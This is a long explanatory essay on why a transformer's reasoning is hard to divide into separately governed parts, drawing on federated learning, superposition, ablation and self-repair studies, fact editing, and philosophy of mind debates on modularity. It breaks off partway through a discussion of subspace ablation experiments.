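# Federating Thinking: Why a Neural Network's Thoughts Are Hard to Divide into Separately Governed Parts

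## What it means to divide a model's thinking

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer writes. The networks behind today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of public text, and some now also learn from the private records of companies and hospitals. These organisations often want to pool what they know while keeping control of it. Engineers have worked out how to split the data, the computing and the storage of the finished model among them, but splitting the model's reasoning is much harder.

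Federating thinking means dividing a system's reasoning into parts, each under its own authority, while the system still reasons as one. The phrase is an analogy to politics, not an established technical term. The states of a federation keep their own laws on some matters but still belong to one country.

Suppose a hospital group and a drug maker each contribute knowledge to one model. The hospital group's patient records show the blood level above which a common heart medicine starts to disturb the heart's rhythm. The drug maker's unpublished trial results show that its new drug slows a liver enzyme that clears many other medicines from the body. A doctor asks the model whether the new drug is safe for a patient who already takes the heart medicine and is close to that level. The model needs both sources to answer, because the new drug slows the enzyme that clears the heart medicine, so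 the heart medicine will build up in the patient's blood and may pass the safe level.

Both contributors are happy to help this doctor. But the hospital group does not want an insurer to use its records to price policies, and the drug maker does not want a rival to learn how its compound behaves. Each wants a say over what others do with its part of the model, which assumes that the model has such a part.

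### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" can encode what "it" refers to. The feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately.

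Each step computes a change and adds it to the vector. If x is the vector that arrives and f(x) is the change, the vector that leaves is x + f(x). Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so the fortieth layer can use something the third layer added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, appends it to the text, and runs all the layers again.

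A neural network's parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Large models have many billions of them. During training, the software compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Activations, which include the contents of the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes while it handles one input. The doctor's question and a request for a soup recipe run through the same parameters but produce different activations.

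People call such a network a black box, which is slightly misleading, because whoever holds the weights can print out every parameter and every activation. But the printout has no labels. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a function with a name like "check interactions", and anyone who wants to change how the program checks interactions knows where to look. Nobody assigned jobs to the numbers in a transformer. Single neurons (the units that each produce one activation) tend not to have one job each, either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) points out that the neurons of most transformers respond to mixtures of features. One cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

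### Where a thought would be

For the purposes of governance, a model's thoughts are the intermediate results it produces on the way to an answer, whether or not the model is conscious. These results can be in two places.

A model's "thinking" could refer to its activations, which is where its unspoken thoughts are if it has any. Suppose a model computes "the heart medicine will build up" before it writes any word of the answer. That result then exists only as a pattern of numbers in the residual stream, somewhere between the first layer and the last, and it is gone once the computation is over.

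The other place is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in words before its answer. Because it is text, it is easy to divide. An overseer can stop it halfway, delete a sentence, or pass one step to another system. But the model uses its full stack of layers to produce each word, so dividing the text doesn't divide the computation behind it. The architecture also doesn't force the written steps to include everything the answer depended on. Even if the drug maker applies a rule to the text, its trial results might still shape the answer through the activations.

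### When a part counts as governed

A governed part of a system must be identifiable, separable (someone can switch it off or change it without disturbing the rest), and under an authority whose rules can be enforced on it.

Suppose the drug maker withdraws its consent. If nobody can tell which parameters or activations carry the trial results, engineers have no specific part to remove. If engineers can find them, but switching them off also wrecks the model's answers about heart medicines, the drug maker's decision harms the hospital group. If engineers can remove them cleanly, but the hospital group keeps a full copy of the weights in its own data centre, it can keep running the old version. Engineers use the word module for a set of parameters, or a subspace of activations, that serves one function and can be removed without harming other functions. A module is therefore identifiable and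 separable, but it becomes a governed part only when somebody has effective authority over it.

The standard way to check separability is ablation, in which engineers switch off a component, usually by setting its activations to zero while the network runs, and measure what the network can no longer do. A single ablation proves little. If the model fails on questions about drug interactions but still does well on heart medicines after engineers remove component A, that component may have handled drug interactions. But those questions may also just be harder, so that any damage would have hurt them first.

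Neuropsychologists faced the same ambiguity with brain injuries and addressed it with the double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. In a double dissociation, removing part A harms function A and spares function B, while removing part B does the reverse. A difference in fragility cannot explain both results, because each function survives damage that harms the other.

Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience, and they complain that researchers often settle for checking whether a neuron responds more to one function than to another. One of their experiments shows how misleading this proxy can be. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time, on eleven simple cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite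 to a stimulus, and judging which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, 30% of the neurons looked specialised for one task or the other. When the researchers ablated these neurons, the collateral damage far outweighed the selective effect, and the network scored zero for double dissociation.

That result counts against neurons as the parts, but a part can also be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations that may cut across all the neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 3, and that function A depends only on their sum (8) and function B only on their difference (2). Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum to 3 and the difference to −3, which disrupts both functions. Changing the activations to 1 and −1 instead makes the sum zero but keeps the difference at 2, which removes function A and leaves function B unchanged. The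 two functions are therefore perfectly separable, even though both depend on both neurons.

Saha and colleagues do this at scale. They learn a matrix Q that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, with one block for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and convert back with the inverse of Q. Ablating subspaces produced a double dissociation in the networks where ablating neurons had not.

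For the hospital group and the drug maker, passing the test would mean that removing the drug maker's part ruins the model's answers about its compound but not those about heart medicines, and that removing the hospital group's part does the opposite. This would be a real achievement, but the doctor's question needs both parts, so the model would fail to answer it if either were removed. A double dissociation shows that two functions depend on separable parts of the model, but not where the model combines them.

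### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives an older and more general account of what makes a system divisible. Simon uses the example of a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At first, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

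The coefficient r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. In a table of these coefficients that lists the cubicles room by room, the large ones all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every coefficient outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, a single temperature describes the room, and which of its cubicles was warm to begin with hardly affects the rest of the building.

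Both properties would be useful in a federation of thinking. Short-run independence would let the hospital group revise its part without immediately disrupting the drug maker's. Aggregate dependence would mean that only a summary, such as "this drug halves the enzyme's activity", passes between the parts, while the trial records behind it stay where they are. An authority could monitor an exchange that limited.

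Near-decomposability also comes in degrees, because somebody has to choose ε. Simon notes that the stricter the choice, the fewer systems qualify, and that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all the systems one could imagine. He still finds them common in nature, and he explains why with two watchmakers who build watches of about 1,000 parts and have to stop to answer the phone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon did not take that figure literally for biology, but he concluded that systems made of stable sub-assemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

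This reasoning probably does not carry over to neural networks. Training adjusts the parameters together, and a half-trained network is a complete network that performs badly. The watchmaker argument therefore gives no reason to expect nearly separate parts inside a transformer, although training might produce them for other reasons. An exception in Simon's own account also seems relevant. He considers the economy nearly decomposable apart from consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. The residual stream has a similar position in a transformer, since every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

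### Data, training, custody and thinking

Parties can federate at least four things in an AI system, and people who speak of "federated AI" do not always say which they mean. The parties can divide the data, so that each keeps its own records, or the training, so that each does some of the computing. They can divide custody of the weights, meaning who holds the finished model and who may run it. They can also try to divide the model's thinking.

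Dividing the first two is now routine, and the method is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for phones, whose photos and typed messages are too private or too bulky to upload. It proceeds in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current parameters to a random selection of participants.
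2. Each participant trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. Each sends the changed parameters back to the server, and the data stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each participant by its number of training examples, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

The new value of every parameter is w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k, where w_k is participant k's value, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total. Suppose the hospital group trains on 30,000 examples and the drug maker on 10,000. After local training, one parameter is 0.30 in the hospital group's copy and 0.50 in the drug maker's. The server computes 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.35. No one can later separate 0.35 into a hospital portion and a drug maker portion, and in the next round both parties start from it and change it again. The same happens to every other parameter in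 every round.

One experiment in the paper shows especially clearly that the result is a single model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. The method works because the participants' copies never drift far enough apart to be different models.

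Real projects already resemble both halves of the invented case. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes hospitals that train a model locally and send the parameters to a German cloud, where the Berlin company Apheris combines them into one global model. Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK* reports that AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda each fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on their own premises without pooling any structures. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* reports that the share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, which was better than any model fine-tuned on a single partner's data. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest why firms accept the arrangement and why they get no separate parts out of it, because the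 improvement comes from blending.

*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) examines how the blending affects control. It is about artists, but the structure is the same. It distinguishes three layers at which a community can govern its work: storage (where the files sit and who can reach them), circulation (the terms on which the work moves, including payment and the right to withdraw it), and learning (who may train a model on the work, and who holds and governs the resulting model). In the paper's examples, creators govern storage and circulation but not learning. Fifteen British choirs, for instance, consented to the use of their recordings for training through a data trust set up with the Serpentine gallery, but they have no say in who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

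The evidence is a handful of art projects, so it cannot show that governance of the model is impossible. It does show that consent to training is different from authority over the model, and that carefully designed institutions have so far secured only consent. Perry and colleagues list withdrawal after training as an open problem, because the influence of someone's data cannot simply be deleted from a trained model. Mondaq's *Proprietary Data And Specialist AI*, a legal commentary, similarly warns drug companies that their data will keep influencing a model trained on it, even if the contract requires deletion of the original files. An exception is *FlexOlmo* (2025), which proposes a model with a separately trained module for each data owner. The model is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of several sub-networks. Removing a module removes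 its owner's data too.

Custody is another separate matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats who holds the weights, on what terms and under which jurisdiction as the most important facts about a model for governance. A customer who uses a proprietary model through its provider's interface controls the prompt and the safeguards around the call, but not the weights or updates to them. Federated learning allows quite different custody arrangements. In those that Perry and colleagues criticise, the model stays with whoever convened the training. In the drug makers' newer project, according to Apheris, every partner receives the resulting model to run and adapt in its own environment. That is fairer, but it gives each partner less control over its own contribution, since its knowledge is also in its competitors' copies. The parties could instead use secret sharing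 to split the weights into pieces that are useless alone, so that no one could run the model without the others. They would still jointly hold one undivided model, which they could run only as a whole.

OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* describes the consequence for contributors as a bundling problem. A writer cannot let a model use her stories to teach creative writing but forbid it to use them to generate rival stories. If she opts in, she supports every prediction the model makes. OpenMined builds software meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in describing the problem starkly, but the arithmetic of averaging supports its description for models trained in the ordinary way.

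Federating the thinking would mean separating that bundle each time the model is used. When the rival asks about the compound, the drug maker's refusal would have to block whatever part of the computation draws on its trial results, while the hospital group's part kept running. When the doctor asks, both parts would have to run and their results would have to be combined. The step that combines them, "the heart medicine will build up", appears in neither the hospital group's records nor the drug maker's trial data, and it is not obvious which of the two should have authority over it.

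## The view that a thought belongs to the whole network

On one view, nobody can separately govern the thought "the heart medicine will build up" because it is a state of the whole network. Asking which part of the model holds the thought is like asking which part of a lake holds the water level. The case for this view draws on experiments with trained networks and on two arguments from the philosophy of mind that predate transformers.

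### Features that share directions

Neural networks generally use distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many items, unlike a filing cabinet, where each record has its own place. A distributed representation can still have separable parts. In the two-neuron example, the sum and the difference could be separated because they lie at right angles. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all lie at right angles.

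In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They use "feature" to mean roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Each active feature then looks like slight activity in some of the others. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together and a later step can cut off small errors. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as having far more features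 than neurons, but far fewer features active at once than neurons.

For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, that is, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the activations are (−0.5, 0.866). The readings are 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for each of the others. The network sets negative readings to zero, so it recovers the correct strengths.

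Suppose engineers now want to remove feature 1. They delete the component along its direction, which is the first coordinate, and leave (0, 0.866). The reading of feature 2 falls by a quarter, to 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75, even though feature 1 was not active.

Engineers could correct for this by multiplying the remaining readings by 4/3, but that doesn't help when features 2 and 3 are active together. The activations are then (−1, 0), and each of the two features has a reading of 0.5. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 0), so both readings drop to zero and rescaling can't restore them.

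Large models have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Removing a direction whose dot product with a feature is c leaves that feature at 1 − c² of its value. If c is 0.1, the loss is only 1%, so the argument is weak when only one feature is removed. But the drug maker would contribute many features. If engineers remove k independent directions from a space of d dimensions, a feature that points in an unrelated direction keeps on average 1 − k/d of its value. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, removing 1,024 directions would leave the other features at about 0.75 of their value on average, as in the triangle.

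The overlaps are probably not random. The toy networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together and opposite directions to features that never do. If large models behave similarly, the feature for the drug maker's compound may overlap least with other medical features and most with features from unrelated subjects, such as maritime law. An ablation test on medical questions could then find no damage even if the model had become worse at other subjects. This extrapolates from networks with a handful of features, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

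### Computing with shared neurons

Since a thought is something the model computes, it also matters whether networks can compute new features in superposition or only store them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats these as separate problems. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines the harder one, saying that a layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. For example, a layer might have to detect thousands of pairs of conditions, such as "takes the heart medicine" together with "takes the new drug". If each pair had its own neuron, engineers could switch off a single pair, but when there are fewer neurons than pairs, at least some neurons must help to detect several.

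In theory, the savings are large. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two results from 2024. Hänni and colleagues built networks that alternate layers of such pair detection with layers that clean up the accumulated error, and showed that a network d neurons wide can imitate a circuit roughly d^1.5 features wide. Adler and Shavit got close to d² by applying a threshold after each stage. For 4,096 neurons, ignoring some smaller factors, these widths are about 262,000 and 17 million features. Both results rely on networks constructed by hand, so they show what a network's parameters could do but not what training finds.

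*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) compares small networks trained to compute 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. When the training penalty was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more than the usual square does, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. The best solution without sharing neurons between features, which computes half the features exactly and adds a constant to the rest, had about 26 times the loss. This is good evidence that training can find shared computation. But language models train with a different penalty on much messier data, so the result does not show how much of their reasoning works this way.

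### Removing a part and finding its function still there

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing an important component of a model often does less damage than the size of that component's own contribution. If the model's abilities belonged to separate components, the damage should be at least as large as that contribution. They studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of each layer, one layer at a time, with the output the same layer produces for other prompts.

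They then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls after the replacement, including any resulting changes in later layers. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the replacement also removes input that later layers might need. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

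Two reactions explain the difference. A later attention layer adds more to the answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lower it less. These reactions are strongest when a middle layer is removed, where they restore about 70% of the lost score. Removing a middle layer that contributes 10 points would therefore lower the score by only about 3.

This is a problem for the drug maker, because engineers might find the layer that supplies the company's trial results, switch it off, and get much the same answer as before. An auditor who measures importance by ablation would conclude that the layer never mattered much, an inference McGrath and colleagues warn against.

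The same experiments also give evidence that not everything in the network depends on everything else. Apart from the attention layer that took over, the attention layers hardly changed, and McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled". Having a backup for a component doesn't mean that a model has no components.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later measured this effect for single attention heads (the units that work side by side within an attention step) on a million tokens of ordinary text. It found partial repair for many heads in later layers, across model sizes and families. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in an image model with meaningless changes of the same size, and finds that the compensation depends on what the removed block had computed, not only on the size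 of the disturbance.

Backups are also hard to find in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads. Earlier work had documented eight backups for three of its main heads. When the researchers ranked the other 141 heads by the damage from removing each one alone, the eight barely stood out (a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they ranked the heads by how much that damage grew once the three main heads were off, the score was 0.94. Engineers who identify important components by removing them one at a time will therefore miss those that matter only after another part is gone. If the drug maker withdrew, the hospital group might discover that a component it had dismissed now performed some of the drug maker's function.

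*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair is opposition between components that already exists while the intact model runs. Suppose one component adds 10 points to an answer and a later one, a counterweight, always subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. Together they contribute 3. If engineers remove the first component, the counterweight has nothing to subtract from, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10 without any repair. In the GPT-2 task with the documented backups, all seven heads that fitted this account were counterweights. If this explanation holds widely, separation becomes easier, because engineers could measure the coupling in advance and predict what a removal would do.

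Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, show that such opposition is common in normal operation. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions, which would be 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for exact opposites, averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern was absent early in training, so the models learn it. It was also absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

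To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier contribution up and down, and the correction grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they cancelled the contribution entirely, the next layer in some cases pushed in the direction of the missing contribution. The correction also varied by direction, completely reversing the earlier contribution along some directions and amplifying it along others.

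They propose that a layer writes several candidates and the next layer deletes the wrong ones. On reaching "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this directly. If it is right, an authority that monitors one layer could find the drug maker's result there even though the model then discards it. But the selectivity suggests that the layers treat particular subspaces as units, which a strict version of the whole-network view would not predict.

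### Finding a fact and changing it

If each fact had its own place in the network, engineers who found that place should know where to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that the model could reproduce.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact. In their example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again with the original activations restored at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry the information. To change a fact, they mainly used ROME, which adjusts the parameters of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false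 answer.

Edits to the layers that causal tracing identified were not more successful. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, which is what a drug maker that withdraws would want. Across all of them, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

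They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information accumulates over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute. This should not reassure a contributor, because an override may leave the original information in place.

Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that causal tracing can place the same fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded. This is only a handful of examples, but it suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the tracing method itself. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing matched the best layers for editing with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation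 was only 0.33, because editing also worked well at many layers where tracing found little.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers the best evidence that location can matter. In its experiments on editing facts about athletes, choosing the components by hand harmed the model's other abilities less than automatic methods did, and the edits made this way carried over best to multiple-choice questions. On a more general set of facts, the choice of method made little difference to the model's general knowledge. So choosing components by hand can sometimes identify a useful place to edit, at least for a narrow family of facts. Neither this result nor the failures of automatic tracing show whether a model's reasoning has such places.

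### Whether beliefs are separate things

Philosophers argued about the same issue long before there were language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that people's everyday explanations of one another's behaviour treat beliefs as discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. They call this cluster of assumptions propositional modularity.

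One of their examples is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Another is Inspector Clouseau. The butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to reach that conclusion, but everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one he reasoned from, even if nobody knows it.

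The drug maker likewise needs to know whether the model drew on the trial results or worked from published chemistry when it answered a rival. Ramsey and colleagues argue that in some networks this question has no clear meaning.

To show this, they built a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, and trained it to judge 16 propositions such as "dogs have fur". It learned them all and also judged some new ones correctly, accepting that cats have legs and rejecting that cats have scales. Each of its roughly 70 weights and biases helped it judge many propositions, and none stood for a particular one. They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus one more. The two networks differed almost everywhere, and no single difference corresponded to the seventeenth proposition, whereas an older kind of memory model would have stored it as a separate entry.

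They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work this way. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan calls theirs the most widely debated argument from connectionism (the modelling of minds as neural networks) to the denial that beliefs exist.

Some critics objected that the networks were toy models that would never scale to thousands of propositions, and that people can learn one fact at a time without retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this would only show that human memory works differently, and would not refute their claim about what would follow if memory did work like these networks. Stich, answering a later proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark, likewise restated the claim as one about certain sorts of connectionist models.

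Large language models handle far more than thousands of propositions, contrary to the prediction about scale. Transformers also seem to have part of what Ramsey and colleagues said their networks lacked. ROME can change one fact without retraining the model, which is close to what happened to Henry. But ROME can do this at almost any layer, so a successful edit does not identify a discrete state that was the old belief.

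Another reply is that the propositions do have discrete encodings, but inspecting individual weights and units doesn't reveal them. This reply has become more plausible because a function can occupy its own subspace even when it involves every neuron. The next view concerns whether trained networks contain such parts.

Other philosophers denied that everyday psychology implies anything about inner architecture. Perhaps Clouseau's believing that the hotel is closed just means that he would say so if asked and would not try to book a room. This may justify ordinary talk about beliefs, but it does not help the drug maker. The model can "know" that the compound slows an enzyme, in the sense that it answers accordingly, without having a separate component that holds this knowledge and that the drug maker could switch off.

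### Fodor's argument about central thought

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) argues that only part of the mind is modular. His modules are systems for perception and language, and they are typically informationally encapsulated, meaning that they cannot draw on everything else a person knows. For example, two lines of equal length with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* contrasts modules with the "central" systems that form beliefs and make decisions, which are not encapsulated.

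Fodor's reason was that any belief may turn out to be relevant when people decide what else to believe. His model was science, where evidence from one field can overturn a theory in a distant one. *Holism Without Tears* connects this idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of a "web of belief", in which anything could conceivably bear on anything else.

Suppose the doctor mentions that the patient drinks grapefruit juice every morning. Grapefruit juice slows a gut enzyme that breaks down many medicines, so it may affect how much of a drug reaches the patient's blood. Someone who drew one boundary around the hospital group's part of the model and another around the drug maker's might not have thought to let facts about fruit cross them. A rule that stops information from crossing a boundary will sometimes block information that was needed, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.

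Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers reject Fodor's division and hold that the mind is modular throughout, including the systems for reasoning and planning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*. The most important argument for this view, according to *On Fodor's Problem*, is that only a mind made wholly or largely of modules could do its computations in a feasible time, since a mind that had to check every belief before every decision would never finish.

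Fodor recognised the problem, but took it as a reason to doubt that computation could explain central thought. The tractability argument is also weaker for transformers. A standard transformer uses all its parameters for each token rather than searching its stored knowledge item by item, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many of the stored facts are relevant.

*Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book, questions the premise instead. It describes Fodor as having a faith in the integrity of his belief system that the commentator could not have in his own. People do hold beliefs that they never connect. If human thought works despite such gaps, a federated model might too, though it would miss some connections that an undivided model would make.

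Fodor's argument is also not enough to establish the whole-network view. It supports the claim that a good reasoner must be able to draw on all of its knowledge, but that knowledge could still be in separate parts. Any book in a library may bear on a reader's question, even though the books stand on separate shelves. The difficulty Fodor raises would apply to any thinker, including a committee of human experts or a network whose modules passed every ablation test.

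Superposition, self-repair and the gap between locating a fact and editing it were found in networks that engineers trained without asking for separate parts, so other training methods might produce other results. Ramsey and colleagues' argument also concerns a class of networks, and it applies to human thought only if human minds belong to that class.

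## The view that separable parts already exist inside trained networks

Some researchers accept that single neurons have no fixed function but still hold that trained networks have parts. On their view, ordinary training often produces abilities that someone could switch off one at a time, and earlier researchers missed them by examining neurons individually. If this is right, the hospital group and the drug maker need a better way to find the boundaries inside their existing model, rather than a new kind of model.

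### Two additions in one network

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separable parts among a trained network's weights. They froze the weights and trained a mask for one chosen function. The mask keeps a weight with a 1 or removes it with a 0, and training penalises each weight it keeps. The remaining weights form a small network that can still perform the function. Inverting the mask removes only those weights, which shows which other functions relied on them.

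One network learned both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared more weights in the layers next to the input and output than in the layers between. Another network learned to take four numbers a, b, c and d and produce a + b and c + d. It learned addition separately for each sum, whereas a programmer would write it once and reuse it. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut accuracy on the second to 2% and left the first at 99%.

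The modules specialised, but the networks did not reuse them. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on whether two functions used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they did the same thing. Both findings are awkward for the drug maker. If a network can learn one function in two places, engineers who remove one copy may leave another. The two contributors' knowledge also enters and leaves the model as text, and sharing was more likely when inputs and outputs were the same. These were tiny networks doing arithmetic, so the analogy is loose.

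### Reordering, rotating and stretching

A mask can only find parts that line up with the network's own weights or neurons. Saha and colleagues, whose ablations of subspaces succeeded where ablations of neurons failed, measure how far a function can be from lining up and still be separable. Their matrix Q turns the activations h into new coordinates, z = Qh, with a block for each function and a residual block for the rest. They try three kinds of Q:

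- At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so it separates A from B only if they use different neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q may also rotate the space. This is enough when A and B depend on directions at right angles, such as the sum and the difference of two neurons.
- At the linear level, Q may be any map that has an inverse, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. A and B can then depend on directions at other angles.

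Each level allows everything the previous one does.

The linear level is the least intuitive. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 3, function A depends on their sum, and function B depends on the second neuron alone. Removing A by rotation means deleting the component along the direction of the sum, which changes the activations to 1 and −1, so B receives −1 instead of 3. Changing them to −3 and 3 also makes the sum zero but leaves B's input unchanged. This change runs along a direction that has no effect on B, and a linear Q can find it.

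The limit on stretching matters when A and B depend on almost the same thing. If B depended on the first neuron plus 1.01 times the second (8.03), making the two activations sum to zero without affecting B would require changing them to −803 and 803, values the rest of the network would never have received in training.

To learn Q for a pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues train it so that a simple readout can perform task A from block A alone and task B from block B alone. They then run the network on new trials with one block set to zero at every time step, and score the result with a double-dissociation index:

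DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the tasks they should leave intact. The index compares the smaller of s₁ and s₂ with the larger of c₁ and c₂, so one selective ablation can't make up for an unselective one.

For example, one set of networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Their accuracy was about 87.2% on both tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Setting the motion block to zero reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Setting the colour block to zero reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The targeted drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

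The main result concerns the two tasks that share no computation (responding opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger). The researchers compared networks with different activation functions, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. Tanh keeps outputs between −1 and 1, and softplus allows only positive ones.

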